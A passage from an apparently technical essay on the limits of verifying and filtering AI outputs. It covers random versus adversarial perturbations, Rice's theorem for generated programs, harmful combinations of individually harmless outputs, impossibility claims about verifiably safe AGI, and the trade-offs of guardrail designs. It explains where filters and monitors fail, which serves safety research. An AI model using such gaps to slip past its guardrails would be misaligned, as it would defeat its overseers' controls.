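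Loose bounds leave some pixels with an unknown status. Suppose one pixel's score for "road" ranges from 4 to 8 and its score for "pavement" from 2 to 6, but the "road" score is always exactly 2 higher. The label never changes, but the method reports the pixel as unknown because it compares only the separate ranges, which overlap.

### Random changes and deliberate ones

On Cityscapes, the box method left less than 0.08% of pixels unknown, compared with 7–39% for SegCertify and 5–28% for AdaptiveCertify, two earlier methods. This comparison overstates the box method's advantage because the guarantees differ. The earlier methods cover every change to the image up to a given size, but only for a modified network that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. The box method covers the original network, but only for changes drawn at random.

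The difference between random and deliberate changes grows with dimension. A Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million numbers. A random change of a given length moves the image in any one chosen direction by only about 1/2,500 of that length, while an attacker who knows the harmful direction can move it the full length in that direction. A network could therefore pass on 99.9% of random changes and fail on a deliberate one of the same size. Hashemi and colleagues state that they assume random changes and leave a version for worst-case distributions to future work, so their guarantee suits sensor noise much better than attacks.

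Verification of segmentation networks also does not carry over directly to image generators, although their outputs are of similar size. The specification for a segmentation network is that the original labels should stay the same. A generator is supposed to produce new images, and a rule such as "no recognisable picture of a private person" is a semantic predicate. A tight bound on every pixel would not show whether the picture satisfies that rule.

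### Outputs that are programs

Checking even a single generated program can be impossible. A two-line program may run for any length of time on any input, so a program's length is a poor predictor of how hard it is to check.

Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem covers only behaviour, so a filter can still check that a program's text has at most 100 lines.

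The proof uses the halting problem. Take any program P that deletes nothing, and consider:

```
run P
delete the user's files
```

The combined program deletes the files if and only if P finishes. A test that could always determine whether a program deletes files could therefore also determine whether any program finishes, which no algorithm can do.

A guardrail can avoid the problem by rejecting every program whose safety it cannot decide. For example, it may require every loop to have a fixed limit on repetitions, or require a proof that the program is safe. It remains sound, but it must reject infinitely many safe programs. If it rejected only finitely many, a developer could add them to a list of exceptions and obtain the impossible test. How much this reduces the guardrail's usefulness depends on the task. Requiring a limit on every loop is a small restriction for a program that adds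 up invoices, but a serious one for a program that has to search until it finds an answer.

Another option is to check the program's actions as it runs. If every deletion has to pass through a filter, the filter can block a deletion when the program attempts it, and nobody needs to know in advance whether P finishes.

Filtering outputs that are not programs also has a limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some language models can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, provided that standard cryptographic hardness assumptions hold and harm is itself difficult to recognise. This does not affect rules that a filter can evaluate exactly, such as a cap on a payment.

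### Acceptable parts and an unacceptable whole

Designers often check a large output in pieces, but the whole can be unacceptable even when every piece passes. One email may mention a patient's postcode, another the date of birth, and a third the diagnosis. Each may be harmless alone, but together they identify the patient. A report can also mislead by what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true.

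The work of checking combinations grows quickly. A text of 1,000 sentences has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million groups of three, and about 10³⁰¹ groups of any size.

Enforcing a rule about the whole sometimes takes only a little memory, such as a running total for a daily spending cap. For the patient's details, a filter could record which of the three facts it has already released to each recipient and block the last one. This works if the designer knows which facts are dangerous together and the filter can recognise each one exactly, but neither condition holds for a misleading report.

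### Claims that safe general AI is impossible

Several papers use Rice's theorem and related results to argue that nobody can build a general AI and verify that it is safe. These theorems are well established, so the conclusions depend mainly on how the papers define "verify", "safe" and "general".

A widely reported 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and others argued that a superintelligent AI might run any program at all, so ensuring its safety would require a test that works for all programs, and no such test can exist. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, replied that the lack of a general test doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Developers can also build an AI that doesn't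 run arbitrary programs. The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove much about a large trained network, and CSER adds that complex programs may still have unintended consequences.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI (artificial general intelligence) at once. They use strict definitions:

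- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Suppose the system's task is to determine whether programs always finish. The proof constructs a program that runs the system on that same program. If the system answers "it finishes", the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe system can never give that answer, because the answer would then be false, so the program stops. People who trust the system can conclude from this argument that the program finishes, but the system can never give that answer.

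By this definition, a system that solved every other problem would fail to be an AGI if it answered "don't know" to one question about itself, even though that failure harms nobody. The theorem shows that a sound system must sometimes abstain, and Rice's theorem implies the same for a filter. Panigrahy and Sharan note that real systems may rely on other, more practical definitions.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint by Gumbau Mezquita (2026), goes further and claims that verifiably safe AGI is structurally impossible. It defines an AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and can keep rewriting itself. A verifier must be a single algorithm that decides for any such system whether its behaviour is acceptable, in reasonable time and without errors or abstentions. Under these definitions, the first result, that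 no such verifier exists, follows directly from Rice's theorem. The second result, which also uses the theorem, is that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next rewrites itself.

The preprint accepts that someone may verify one fixed, finite system at one moment. Its conclusion therefore does not exclude an AI that is allowed to install a new version of itself only with a proof that it is safe. Such an AI would have to forgo improvements that it couldn't prove safe. The preprint would count this as a loss of generality, which is a real drawback but a much weaker conclusion than "impossible".

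These theorems also concern deciding what a system will do, whereas a filter only has to control which outputs are released. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever propose an insulin dose above 5 units. A filter can cap the dose at 5 units without such an algorithm, and the cap holds even if the program rewrites itself, as long as the program cannot change or bypass the filter. The impossibility results don't rule out this kind of guarantee, but it covers only rules that a filter can evaluate.

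### What each remedy gives up

Gumbau Mezquita describes shields, proof-carrying code, limited planning and isolation of the AI as each giving up generality, a timely verdict or an exact guarantee. This is a useful way to compare remedies for large outputs, even for readers who reject the larger claim.

A restricted output language makes the set of outputs small or regular enough to reason about. Suppose an assistant may only fill in a form with one of four actions, one of 1,000 recipients and a whole-number amount from 1 to 100. A computer can check all 400,000 possible outputs before deployment. But the assistant can't do anything the form doesn't provide for, including harmless things its designer didn't think of.

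Decomposition divides the output into parts and gives each part its own condition, with a proof that the conditions together imply the rule for the whole. For example, a checker can confirm that a million numbers are sorted by splitting them into 1,000 blocks and checking that each block is sorted and that its last number is no greater than the next block's first. These conditions reject no sorted list, because the blocks interact only at their edges. Conditions for a shared budget can be too strict. If ten agents may spend 1,000 in total and each gets a fixed limit of 100, every agent can be checked alone and the total stays within budget, but an agent that needs 150 has to stop at 100 even if the other nine spend nothing. Decomposition also requires somebody to find the conditions, and nobody knows which conditions on the parts of a report would ensure that the whole isn't misleading.

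A guardrail can require a proof with each output, as in proof-carrying code. The model then has to find the proof, and the guardrail only checks it. The guardrail rejects any acceptable output for which the model can't find a proof in time. This approach helps with large outputs, but it doesn't help with vague rules because a proof needs an exact specification.

A guardrail can check a low-dimensional summary instead of the full output, such as the 16 key points on the runway or a power grid's total generation. This can be fast and easy to understand. But two outputs with the same summary get the same verdict, even if only one is safe, as happened with the maze filters whose latents omitted the block.

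The first three remedies reject some acceptable outputs but keep the guarantee. A summary can lose the guarantee unless the designer also proves a limit on what the summary leaves out. Hashemi and colleagues set this limit statistically by measuring the compression error, then enlarge their set to allow for it. This loosens their bounds, but the bounds still apply to the full output of up to 8.3 million numbers.
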